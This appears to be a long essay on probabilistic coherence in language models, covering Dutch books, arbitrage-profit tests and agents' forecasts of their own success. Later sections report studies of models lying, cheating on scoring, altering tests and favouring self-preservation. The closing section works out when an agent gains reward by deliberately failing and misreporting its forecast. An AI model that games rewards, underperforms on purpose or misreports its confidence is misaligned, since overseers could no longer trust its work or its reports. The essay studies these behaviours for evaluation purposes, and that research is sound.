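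A logical inductor has to price sentences about its own prices, because a language that can describe computations can also describe the one that sets those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider, for each day n, a sentence that is true if and only if its price on day n is below 0.5. If the price were clearly below 0.5, a trader could buy the sentence and collect 1, and if it were clearly above, a trader could sell the sentence and owe nothing. The price of each day's sentence therefore approaches 0.5 over time. A bettor who could act on the exact price would still win about 0.5 a day. The traders can't do this because their orders must change continuously with the price, so none of them can buy just below 0.5 and sell just above it.

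The reasoner also comes to know its own credences approximately. If its credence in a sentence lies within an interval and is more than a small margin from either end, the reasoner becomes almost certain that the credence lies in that interval. The margin shrinks towards zero over time but never reaches it. For sentences whose truth depends on whether the reasoner's credence in them is above or below 0.5, the reasoner knows that its credence is very close to 0.5 but remains unsure which side it falls on. That uncertainty lets its credences approach coherence without contradiction.

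Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that a person can be grossly ignorant of her own beliefs without being incoherent or open to a sure loss, provided that her opinions about those beliefs are connected in the right way with the beliefs themselves. Many philosophers have held instead that a rational person must mostly know what she believes to avoid these two results. A person who says L may be able to have a coherent credence in it only if she does not know precisely how confident she is.

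## Tests of coherence on language models

Dutch book arguments mostly involve imaginary people, but researchers can ask a language model for thousands of probabilities and calculate what a bettor could win from its actual answers. A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats.

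A language model's token probabilities at each step always sum to 1, but this doesn't make its answers about the world coherent. A model might assign 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no" when asked whether it will rain, but 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no" when asked whether it will stay dry. The probabilities for each question sum to 1, but the two "yes" probabilities sum to 1.3.

### Does a stated probability report a credence?

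Researchers measure a model's credences in several ways. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates these with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is and accept its answer, such as 75 per cent. They can ask a hundred times who directed the film and count how often the model names Fincher. Or they can ask "True or false?" and read off the probability of the token "True". These figures need not agree, and if they don't, anyone who treats one of them as the model's credence has to explain why.

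Keeling and Street think that scientists who attribute credences to models mean it literally. These scientists want models to be honest about their confidence, and they worry that a model might give well-calibrated answers merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. The worry makes sense only if the model has its own level of confidence, which its answers could misrepresent. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that current methods may fail to detect credences even if models have them.

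A model that states a probability has predicted which statement about probability is likely to follow the question. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that this is a different task from judging how likely the event is, and that it leads to incoherence. An invented example shows how. Suppose A and B exclude each other, and a model finds three coherent opinions about them equally likely to appear in text:

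| Opinion | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the model always states the most likely figure, it will answer 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for "A or B", because each figure appears in two of the three opinions. These answers are incoherent, even though each opinion is coherent. If the model picks figures at random instead, its answers to separate questions may come from different opinions, so they may also be incoherent.

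Goldstein concludes that any such predictor will be vulnerable to a Dutch book. He assumes that the model is unsure which figure to state, and a model that was sure of one coherent opinion would not be vulnerable. He also acknowledges that a model may avoid the problem within a single conversation, because its earlier answers are part of the text it continues.

Incoherent answers wouldn't by themselves show that models lack credences, because people have incoherent credences too. Goldstein's more fundamental objection is that beliefs cause actions by combining with desires, whereas a model's internal probabilities produce text without reference to any desire. These probabilities could therefore have the structure of credences without playing the same role in causing action. The objection would be weaker against a coding agent that ran extra tests whenever it was unsure of its code, though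 one would still have to show that the same internal state produced both the tests and the stated probability.

Ramsey's method would measure a language model's credences by its choices between gambles. The model would need consistent preferences among the gambles' outcomes, and it isn't clear what outcomes would meet this condition. A model that answers a question with a percentage is not choosing between gambles, since it gains or loses nothing by its answer.

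Andrews describes a test that comes closer. The model divides a budget between tickets that pay out in different circumstances, at prices that change from round to round. Suppose it buys more rain tickets than dry-weather tickets when both cost 0.5, but more dry-weather tickets when these cost 0.6 and rain tickets cost 0.4. If each extra unit of money is worth no more to the model than the last, the first choice requires a credence in rain of at least 0.5 and the second a credence of at most 0.4, so no single credence explains both. A 2015 theorem by the economists Echenique and Saito identifies every pattern of purchases that fails in this way.

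Andrews knows of no such test on a language model, but he reports that in 2026 Yamin and colleagues compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions and found that the probabilities didn't fully explain the decisions. This is some evidence that the stated figures are not credences in Ramsey's sense. Most tests of coherence don't address this question and check only whether the figures are consistent with each other.

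### Fourteen questions about one day's return

In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found incoherent probability judgements in several families of models, though Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) point out in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that the study used only simple cases with two events. In 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested forecasts linked by negation, conjunction and conditional probability. According to Andrews, they found substantial violations even in models that reason at length before answering, and found that consistency predicted accuracy. Such tests check for particular kinds of violation, whereas arbitrage profit, the distance from the stated credences to the nearest coherent ones, detects any violation among the answers.

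Andrews and Sarkar calculated it for fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They drew 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day, for 100 cases in total. They gave each model the stock's last sixty daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. On the same scale, they split the next day's possible returns into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and above 1. These ranges combine to form fourteen events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model answered a question about each event in a separate session, without access to its other answers, and a linear program then found the bettor's best set of bets.

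One especially incoherent set of answers included these three:

| Next day's return | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.4000 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.3833 |
| From −1 to 1 | 0.8167 |

The probabilities for the two narrow ranges should add up to the probability for the wide range, but their sum is only 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. The bettor buys a third of a bet on each narrow range and sells a third of a bet on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the bettor keeps a third of the difference, or about 0.011 per unit staked. Raising both narrow probabilities by about 0.011 and lowering the wide one by the same amount would make the three coherent.

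GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average arbitrage profit, at 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199, which means that making its fourteen answers coherent required changing at least one of them by about 0.2 on average. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of 0.01 or more in six of the 100 cases. Rounding can't explain these profits, because the models answered to four decimal places, and rounding to that precision produces a profit of at most 0.00005.

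The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216. But the rankings by coherence and by accuracy were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. This doesn't show that removing a model's incoherence would make it more accurate, since a better model may do better at both. Some of the models finished training after the period tested, so they may have learned some of the outcomes. That could have made them look more accurate than they were, although remembering every outcome would also have made them perfectly coherent.

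Questions with closer logical links produced more incoherence. Adding questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of the same size. Each set had eight questions, four on the ranges for stock A and four on combinations of a range for A with a range for stock B. In the linked sets, the combinations paired one range for A with every range for B, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range for A. In the other sets, each combination used a different range for A. The average profit was 0.001 higher in the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

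They ran these comparisons, and most of their other variations, only on GPT-OSS-120B. Seven of the variations added a remark that should not have affected coherence, and most of these raised the arbitrage profit. It rose when the user mentioned drinking coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70 per cent. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came when the user expressed optimism about the stock or reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent.

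A suggested figure could cause incoherence by pulling the probabilities of an event and its complement towards the same number. Suppose a model would have given 0.2 to an event and 0.8 to its complement, but moves each answer a quarter of the way towards a suggested 0.7. It now gives 0.325 and 0.775, which sum to 1.1. The remark about coffee contains no figure, so its effect needs another explanation. Helpful information had mixed effects. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced incoherence, but telling the model to count the returns in each range and start from those proportions increased it.

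When Andrews and Sarkar asked all fourteen questions in one query, the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B fell to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced incoherence, while pairing events with a weaker logical connection increased it. Because 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, the incoherence in this model, at least, doesn't come mainly from random choice between several opinions. However, a model that always states the most likely figure could still be incoherent in the way Goldstein describes.

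All these questions concern share returns, and the ranking of the fifteen models might change with a different prompt. The method can be used much more widely because it doesn't require anyone to know the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single days two, five and ten years ahead and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

### Do separate conversations belong to one believer?

Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast with questions about politics, business and technology. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on thirty scenarios. Ten paired a claim with its negation, ten used six thresholds, each harder to reach than the last, and ten worded one claim in two ways.

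Gemini gave a 35 per cent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and, in another conversation, an 88 per cent chance that it would not. It gave a 60 per cent chance that Russia would control at least 70 per cent of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80 per cent chance that it would control at least 75 per cent. When related questions were asked in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and test produced coherence violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they were asked in the same conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10 per cent, and Gemma violated coherence in only one scenario out of thirty.

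Filbry and colleagues counted every violation, however small, so these rates don't measure how incoherent the answers were. The models' answers were also partly random, and a small random difference can put two of six thresholds in the wrong order. Some of the paired wordings differ slightly in meaning. A court can temporarily block restrictions on postal voting without striking them down, so Qwen's 70 per cent for blocking and 60 per cent for striking down would be coherent. Gemini's 30 and 35 per cent would still be incoherent.

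Results are better within one conversation because the model can see its earlier answers. After giving a 35 per cent probability of a blockade, it can subtract to get 65 per cent for no blockade without reassessing the situation in Taiwan. The second answer then fits the first, but this does not show that the first was reasonable.

Modern models can, however, do the calculations that coherence requires. In another experiment, Filbry and colleagues gave models a complete statistical description of some invented proteins and the result of a measurement. The correct credence in one protein was 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 when it answered immediately and 0.967 when it could reason first. On a harder problem that required a simulation, Gemini couldn't run code, but it described running a simulation anyway and gave one protein a credence of 0.85. The correct figure was 0.26, and Gemini answered 0.27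 when it could run code. The failures across conversations are therefore unlikely to come from ignorance of the laws of probability.

Whether they are failures of rationality depends on who the believer is. Christensen pointed out that a husband and wife can price the same bet differently without either being irrational. Goldstein similarly distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which lasts for only one conversation. If every conversation has its own believer, Gemini's 35 and 88 per cent belong to different believers, and neither has broken a law of probability.

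But spouses have different memories and evidence, which can justify different credences. In these tests, two conversations with one model use the same trained network and differ only in the question and in random choices of words. A permissivist can excuse two people who weigh the same evidence by different standards, but it is hard to say what would give two runs of one network different standards. The two runs are more like one person who answers a question, forgets it and then answers another. She never has both answers in mind, so she can't be blamed for overlooking the conflict. Still, if her opinion about Taiwan depends on whether the question contains the word "not", she has a bad way of forming opinions, even if she never holds two incoherent credences at once.

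This argument works only when the conversations supply the same evidence. If one user has uploaded a report on Chinese naval movements, the model should answer differently in that conversation. Andrews also advises testing coherence within a single role, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities in every role.

The number of believers hardly matters in practice. A company that let customers bet at its model's prices would lose money to anyone who opened two conversations, and a user who collects forecasts one at a time can't combine them safely. Filbry and colleagues suggest that a system should keep an explicit record of its credences across conversations, but they leave building one to future work.

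### A model fitted to authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy's single-author preprint, which no outside expert has reviewed, offers an explanation for why a model's answers depend on the wording of the question. The explanation starts from the fact that the people who wrote the model's training text disagree with one another.

Suppose two authors each wrote half of a language model's training text. The first always asserts a certain claim and writes formally 80 per cent of the time. The second always denies it and writes formally 20 per cent of the time. Both write casually otherwise. Formal passages about the claim then assert it 80 per cent of the time, and casual ones 20 per cent. A model that has learned to predict this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when a user asks formally and 0.2 when a user asks casually. A bettor can buy a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true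 for 0.2 in a casual conversation, sell the same bet for 0.8 in a formal one, and keep 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not change these probabilities, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

Style is good evidence about which author is writing, so one might object that the model has reasoned correctly. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that a user's style is no evidence about whether the claim is true. The reply is sound, and it implies that the mistake is treating a predictor of text as a forecaster. But his theorem covers only models trained purely to predict text. Developers usually train a model further on answers that people prefer, and we can't tell from the theorem how much of the dependence on style remains afterwards.

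He also measured it in four small models, three versions of Qwen 2.5 and one other, using their token probabilities as credences. When all the questions had the same format, the median arbitrage profit was below 0.03 for every model. But the average profit between Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false questions was 0.15 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.06 for the largest. The largest was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median profit on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths was above 0.4, out of a possible 0.5.

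These results fit the theorem but don't test it, because Dragonevskiy noticed the pattern only after his planned analysis had found almost no incoherence. They are also sensitive to technical details. He discarded his first run because one answer letter matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers.

Overconfidence may also partly explain the low figures within one format and the greater coherence of the larger Qwen models. Credences of 1 in a claim and 0 in its negation are coherent whether or not the claim is true, so a model can get a low arbitrage profit by being certain of everything. The largest Qwen model was close to certain in nearly all its answers, while the smallest was much less certain. The fourth model, SmolLM3, was more confident about real facts than about invented people and objects, as it should be.

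### Training for coherence

A computer can calculate arbitrage profit without knowing the right answers, so developers can also use that profit as a penalty in training. Dragonevskiy trained the smallest Qwen model to answer factual questions and penalised it by what a bettor could win on claims paired with their negations, and on the same claim in two formats. On new claims, the median profit from negations was 0.003, compared with 0.33 for a version trained on the facts alone.

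Two of the four runs achieved this but lost accuracy, doing no better than chance on questions such as which of several things is the largest, given a chain of comparisons. The model could keep the penalty low by assigning a credence of 0.5 to everything, or by adopting extreme credences that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts. Both strategies are coherent, and the second is like that of the man who was certain of a 150 per cent rise.

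Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth he knew. In ten new runs, the average profit between formats was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the version trained only on facts, and accuracy on facts was 85 per cent, compared with 83. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The squared-error penalty without the bettor didn't reduce the profit between formats, so that improvement came from the bettor. The same settings were less reliable on the largest Qwen model, where one run in four collapsed, though a small follow-up with adjusted settings avoided this.

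He set his criteria for success before each experiment but didn't file them with an outside registry. Most of his test questions came from the same kinds of template as the training questions. He tried only one template that was absent from training, a new wording of negation. Most of the improvement carried over to that template in a second trained model, Phi-3.5. So far, the results show that a penalty can remove particular kinds of incoherence in small models, but that it needs to be combined with something that rewards truth.

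A repair that takes less compute is to move the model's answers to the nearest coherent credences without changing the model. Dragonevskiy also tried this on the untrained model. It raised the share of correct answers by 8.5 percentage points on claims paired with their negations, but lowered it by 3.3 points on pairs of paraphrases. This doesn't contradict the accuracy argument for coherence, which concludes that squared error will be smaller in every world, not that more answers will be on the right side of 0.5. If a model gives a true claim 0.55 in one wording and 0.25 in another, averaging them to 0.40 reduces the total squared error from 0.765 to 0.72 but makes the first answer wrong.

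Other repairs teach models to handle evidence better. Andrews reports that in 2026 Qiu and colleagues trained models on the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and that the improvement carried over to new tasks. Kim and colleagues trained models to respect a condition much like Reflection, which ties present predictions to expected later ones. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model only for forecasting real events well, and its forecasts also became more coherent.

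A penalty on arbitrage profit can be used to train a model on questions that nobody can answer yet, whereas rewarding good forecasts requires known answers. Andrews and Sarkar suggest applying the penalty to groups of related questions, because the model they studied most closely was almost perfectly coherent when it considered all fourteen questions together. They haven't yet tested whether a model trained this way would remain coherent when it is asked the questions one at a time.

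## What language models say about their own success and behaviour

Questions about share returns show whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. When researchers ask a model about its own performance, they can also check whether its answers are accurate by running the task many times and counting the successes. The model may have information about itself that an observer lacks, and it has some control over the outcome.

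### Forecasts of success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose repairs change about four files on average. They asked separate runs of each model how likely its work was to succeed. Some runs saw only the task and the existing code, some reviewed the finished repair, and some reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs.

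| Model | Tasks completed | Average forecast before the work | Average forecast on review | Average forecast when looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts were also poor at distinguishing successes from failures. If we pick one success and one failure at random, a useful forecast should usually be higher for the success. For forecasts made before the work, this happened in 62 per cent of pairs for GPT, 53 per cent for Gemini and 64 per cent for Claude, where guessing would give 50. On review the figures were slightly lower for all three, although the reviewer had more information. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. In one case, a reviewer gave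 an 85 per cent chance of success to a one-line fix that failed. The fix added a field to a list, and another reviewer, who was looking for bugs, noticed that later code would drop the field again and gave it 25 per cent.

In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both more confident in GPT's repairs than in Gemini's, so a bias towards their own work doesn't explain the results.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families could predict their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before making its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but there was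 no such trend among the Llama or GPT models.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested two small models and one much stronger one on command-line tasks. On the 100 tasks in the TBLite benchmark, the models' average forecasts of their own success exceeded their actual success rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the strong model, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points respectively. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Nothing in the task description could have shown that the forecast was reasonable for GLM-5.2 but far too high for Qwen3.5-9B.

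These figures may be closer to credences than the stated probabilities in most coherence tests, because Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models acted on them. In a simulated job market, a contract paid $1 if the model completed a task and cost it $1 if it failed. Somebody who cares only about the money should accept whenever her credence in success is above 0.5. Across 512 sequences of nine contracts, the models' choices roughly maximized expected utility at their stated credences, with some aversion to risk. The choices were still suboptimal because the credences were too high. The dollars were imaginary, so the experiment falls some way short of Ramsey's method, but the stated credences did predict choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for questions on other subjects. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per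 cent of the predictive value of a belief inferred from many different responses, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary.

### One forecast, several standards

Suppose the coding agent has Gemini's record and reviews its own finished repair. It gives credence 0.77 to the repair passing and 0.23 to it failing. These credences sum to 1, so no Dutch book exists, and Skyrms, Christensen and Howson would find no inconsistency either.

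A bettor who knows the record can still expect to profit by selling the agent, for 0.77, a bet that pays 1 if the repair passes. He keeps the 0.77 if the repair fails and loses 0.23 if it passes. Since only 22 per cent pass, he gains 0.55 per bet on average. Over ten such bets he loses money only if eight or more repairs pass, and the chance of that is about one in six thousand if the tasks are independent. In practice this is as good as a Dutch book, but it isn't one, because the agent wins in some possible worlds.

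Gemini's forecasts on review also did badly on squared error. They averaged 0.65, whereas answering 0.22 every time would have averaged 0.17. The accuracy argument for probabilism still does not rule out credences of 0.77 and 0.23, because no other pair is more accurate in every world. The forecasts did badly because they were far from how the tasks actually turned out. They fail by the standard of Ramsey's logic of truth for the same reason, since it judges a habit by how often it leads to truth.

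Keynes would first ask what the agent knew. If it has the record of 100 tasks and knows nothing that sets this task apart, the evidence supports a credence near 0.22. Ann, who began with an even spread over all pass rates, would have a credence of 0.23. The agent may have noticed something that makes this repair better than usual, but it would need strong evidence to move from 0.22 to 0.77, and the reviewers' reasons in this experiment hardly distinguished good repairs from bad ones.

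Without the record, Keynes would have less basis for criticising the agent or recommending a credence. He couldn't recommend one half by default, because his principle of indifference requires indivisible alternatives and a repair can fail in many ways. The probability may then have no numerical value. The agent could still judge that it is more likely to pass an easy task than a hard one, and if its training text included the scores of similar models, those would also be relevant. But an average credence of 99 per cent before starting would need very strong evidence, which the agent is unlikely to have for each of a hundred tasks of mixed difficulty.

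A user who has the log and an agent that lacks it can therefore both be right to hold different credences about the same repair, like the two people who know different amounts about the man who swallowed arsenic. The user should act on her own credence because it is based on more evidence.

In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that each model had an even chance of being able to do, and left earlier contracts and results in the conversation so that the model had a record of them. By the ninth contract several models had lowered their forecasts, but every model's average forecast was still above 0.5. Coherence allows this. Ben, who began with the opinions of someone who had watched nine passes in a row, would still have a credence of 14/19, or 0.74, after four passes in eight tasks. A permissivist might even excuse him, because eight results are few, and a model may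 have fewer, since it doesn't learn how it would have done on contracts it declines. Keynes would ask what supported Ben's starting point. The first experiment suggests that nothing supported a similar starting point for these models, since they were overconfident across more than a thousand tasks.

Forecasts made at different times can also conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at 58 per cent on average when a quarter of the way through its tasks, and at 17 per cent when three-quarters through. Its estimate fell in 97 per cent of tasks, by about as much in successes as in failures. A bettor who sold the agent a bet paying 1 on success at the earlier point and bought it back at the later one would have made 0.41 on average, whether or not the repair succeeded. This profit was not guaranteed, because the price could have risen. If the agent expected the drop, however, it would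 violate Reflection and be open to a sure loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates that, in a betting set-up with bounded liability, a bettor can guarantee a profit of at most D/(1 + D) of the agent's starting wealth. For a yes-or-no question, D is the gap between the agent's present credence and the later credence it expects to have. With a gap of 0.41, the maximum is 29 per cent.

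### Three steps that don't fit the whole

A real Dutch book requires forecasts that conflict at one time, and an agent that plans its work in stages can easily produce some. Suppose Pass happens exactly when three steps all succeed. The coding agent finds the fault, mends it without touching the tests, and breaks nothing else that the tests check. Its credences are:

- 0.9 that it will find the fault
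- 0.8 that it will mend the fault, given that it finds it
- 0.5 that it will break nothing else, given that it finds and mends the fault

The law for conditional credences then requires a credence in Pass of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The agent gives 0.6, as it did at the start.

The bettor sells the model a bet on Pass for 0.6 and buys the same payoff from it in stages, staking the winnings from each step on the next. He spends 0.36 on 0.4 of a bet that the model will find the fault. If it does, he collects 0.4, which buys half a bet that it will repair the fault. If he wins that too, he has 0.5, the price of a whole bet on the last step. To set all the prices in advance, he makes the later bets at the start as conditional bets, which are void if an earlier step fails.

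| The agent's results | Doesn't find the fault | Finds it, doesn't mend it | Mends it, breaks something else | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 0.4 of a bet on finding, at 0.9 | +0.36 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Sells 0.5 of a bet on mending, at 0.8 | void | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sells a bet on breaking nothing else, at 0.5 | void | void | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Buys a bet on Pass at 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
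| Total | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

The loss is the difference between 0.6 and 0.36. The bettor doesn't need to know the agent's record, and he would win the same amount from an agent that passed every task. The Dutch book also doesn't show which figure is wrong. An agent with a long record of passing 60 per cent of its tasks should probably raise its credences in the steps.

If the three figures were plain credences in separate claims instead of conditional ones, the laws would allow any credence in the conjunction from 0.2 to 0.5. The figure of 0.6 would still be too high, because Pass entails the last step, but the guaranteed loss would fall to 0.1. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a case in which multiplying perfectly calibrated plain credences produces the wrong answer. Two steps each succeed half the time. The whole task succeeds half the time if the steps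 always succeed or fail together, and never if exactly one fails on every run, but the product is a quarter in both cases. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a system that splits the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims, asks a model for its confidence in each, and multiplies the results. Multiplying is correct if the smaller claims are independent, or if the model judges each one assuming the earlier ones are true.

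A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that had fully tested the coherence of a model's forecasts about itself. The method Andrews and Sarkar applied to share returns would need little change to do this. A researcher could ask about Pass, Fail, Edit and their combinations in separate conversations, add the steps, and compute the arbitrage profit.

The same search found no study that had asked models for credences about their own retraining or replacement. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It asks models whether a company should replace one system with another, with the model playing the system in use, its proposed successor or a neutral party. The answers are recommendations, which don't show how likely the model thinks replacement is, just as a person can argue that she should keep her job while being certain she will lose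 it. Forecasts of replacement would be hard to check against frequencies, since a developer retires a given model only once. Researchers could still test whether the forecasts are coherent before the outcome is known, for example by checking that a model is no more confident of replacement within one year than within two.

### Forecasts of behaviour

An agent that alters tests may still count its task as complete, so a user also needs to know how it is likely to behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared the behaviour of twelve models with their own predictions of it, counting three of the models twice, with and without reasoning. Its nine evaluations covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, cheating on a task's scoring and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Each evaluation had many conditions. For example, the evaluation on giving up correct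 answers used school and university subjects as its conditions, and the model had to predict how often it would give way in each subject.

Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by correlation, which is 1 if predicted and actual rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
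| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A separate model, shown the same record | +0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The correlations of +0.24 and +0.35 aren't quite comparable, because the higher one comes from the average of many models' answers, and averaging removes some of the noise in any single answer. The gap therefore doesn't prove that models describe each other better than they describe themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar compared answers one model at a time, the correlation was +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. This very small difference fits their conclusion that the models' answers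 mostly describe AI assistants in general.

The results were poor even though there were individual differences to predict. In the evaluations of whether an agent follows a company's policies, models differed a great deal in where they went wrong. They were more alike in which school subjects were difficult for them, so a general theory of AI assistants should predict those difficulties well.

Asking a model about itself changed the level of its forecasts, which correlation does not measure. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, predictions from a description were 0.15 lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give way to objections 0 per cent of the time in every subject. Such forecasts are coherent but uninformative, as are those of an agent that answers 0 for Edit in every task.

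Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, got a more favourable result with a narrower question. They gave models 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each. Each model reasoned at length through each dilemma ten times, and they recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked the model, with reasoning switched off, to predict what it would choose after reasoning. For comparison, they also asked for an immediate choice. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

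So before it reasoned, the model had some information about where its reasoning would lead, though this may not be information about itself. Asking the model what it would decide after careful thought may prompt a more careful answer, and Naphade and colleagues suggest that the question makes the model attend more evenly to the details of the dilemma. Asking what a capable AI agent in general would choose, as Blandfort and Pawar did, would help to separate the two explanations.

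### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

Naphade and colleagues also had models predict one another's behaviour on this task and three others, such as guessing the fifth word of a reply. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021).

Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's record to make the same predictions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it used information the record didn't contain. The textbook contrasts this with a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, in which models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than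 they matched those of other models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a comparison like Binder's with two small models, and found that a model predicted how its own answers would change under a different prompt no better than the other model did.

Models' explanations of their answers have given better results than their forecasts. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model does, even a stronger one. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason at length before answering, also showed it.

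*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) looked for a causal link between models' internal states and their reports of those states. Lindsey added the pattern of internal activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, before it could have appeared in their own text. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

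These findings conflict less than they seem to. The favourable ones mostly concern a single answer or a state that exists while the model is running, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. They suggest that the computation behind an answer may contain a property of that answer, but that no single computation contains a rate across situations. Similarly, a person can notice that she is annoyed without knowing how often she interrupts people. Forecasting success on a long task is more like knowing how often she interrupts.

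*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) requires more than accuracy to count a self-report as introspection. In one experiment it reviews, researchers trained models to choose between options according to random weights, and the models could later report those weights in a fresh conversation. The models may have monitored their own decisions, or they may have looked up a fact about their preferences that training had stored. Which of these happened matters a great deal for whether models are self-aware, but very little for whether their credences are rational, because a stored fact is as good evidence as introspection if it is still true.

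### When the forecast changes the reward or the act

The discussion so far assumes that an agent's forecast reports its credence. But if a user gives the job to whichever agent forecasts success most confidently, an agent can improve its chance of getting the job by answering 0.99, whatever its credence. Incentives could also explain the models' low predictions of their own harmful behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar varied the models' incentives but couldn't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

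Rewarding accuracy might improve a model's forecasts of its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation and to estimate its probability of success at every step. The model received a reward of 1 for success and up to 1 more for accuracy, calculated as 1 minus the squared error of its forecast.

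An agent that controls the outcome could earn the accuracy reward by failing on purpose and forecasting failure. Whether this pays depends on the weights. Let p be its chance of success if it tries, and let accuracy count w times as much as success. Trying and forecasting p earns on average

p + w(1 − p(1 − p)),

while failing on purpose and forecasting 0 earns w. Failing is better whenever w(1 − p) is greater than 1. With equal weights that can't happen, because w is 1 and 1 − p is at most 1. If accuracy counted twice as much, an agent with a 20 per cent chance would do better to give up. Hathidara's weights were equal, and the agent's success rate in the simulation stayed at about 20 per cent.

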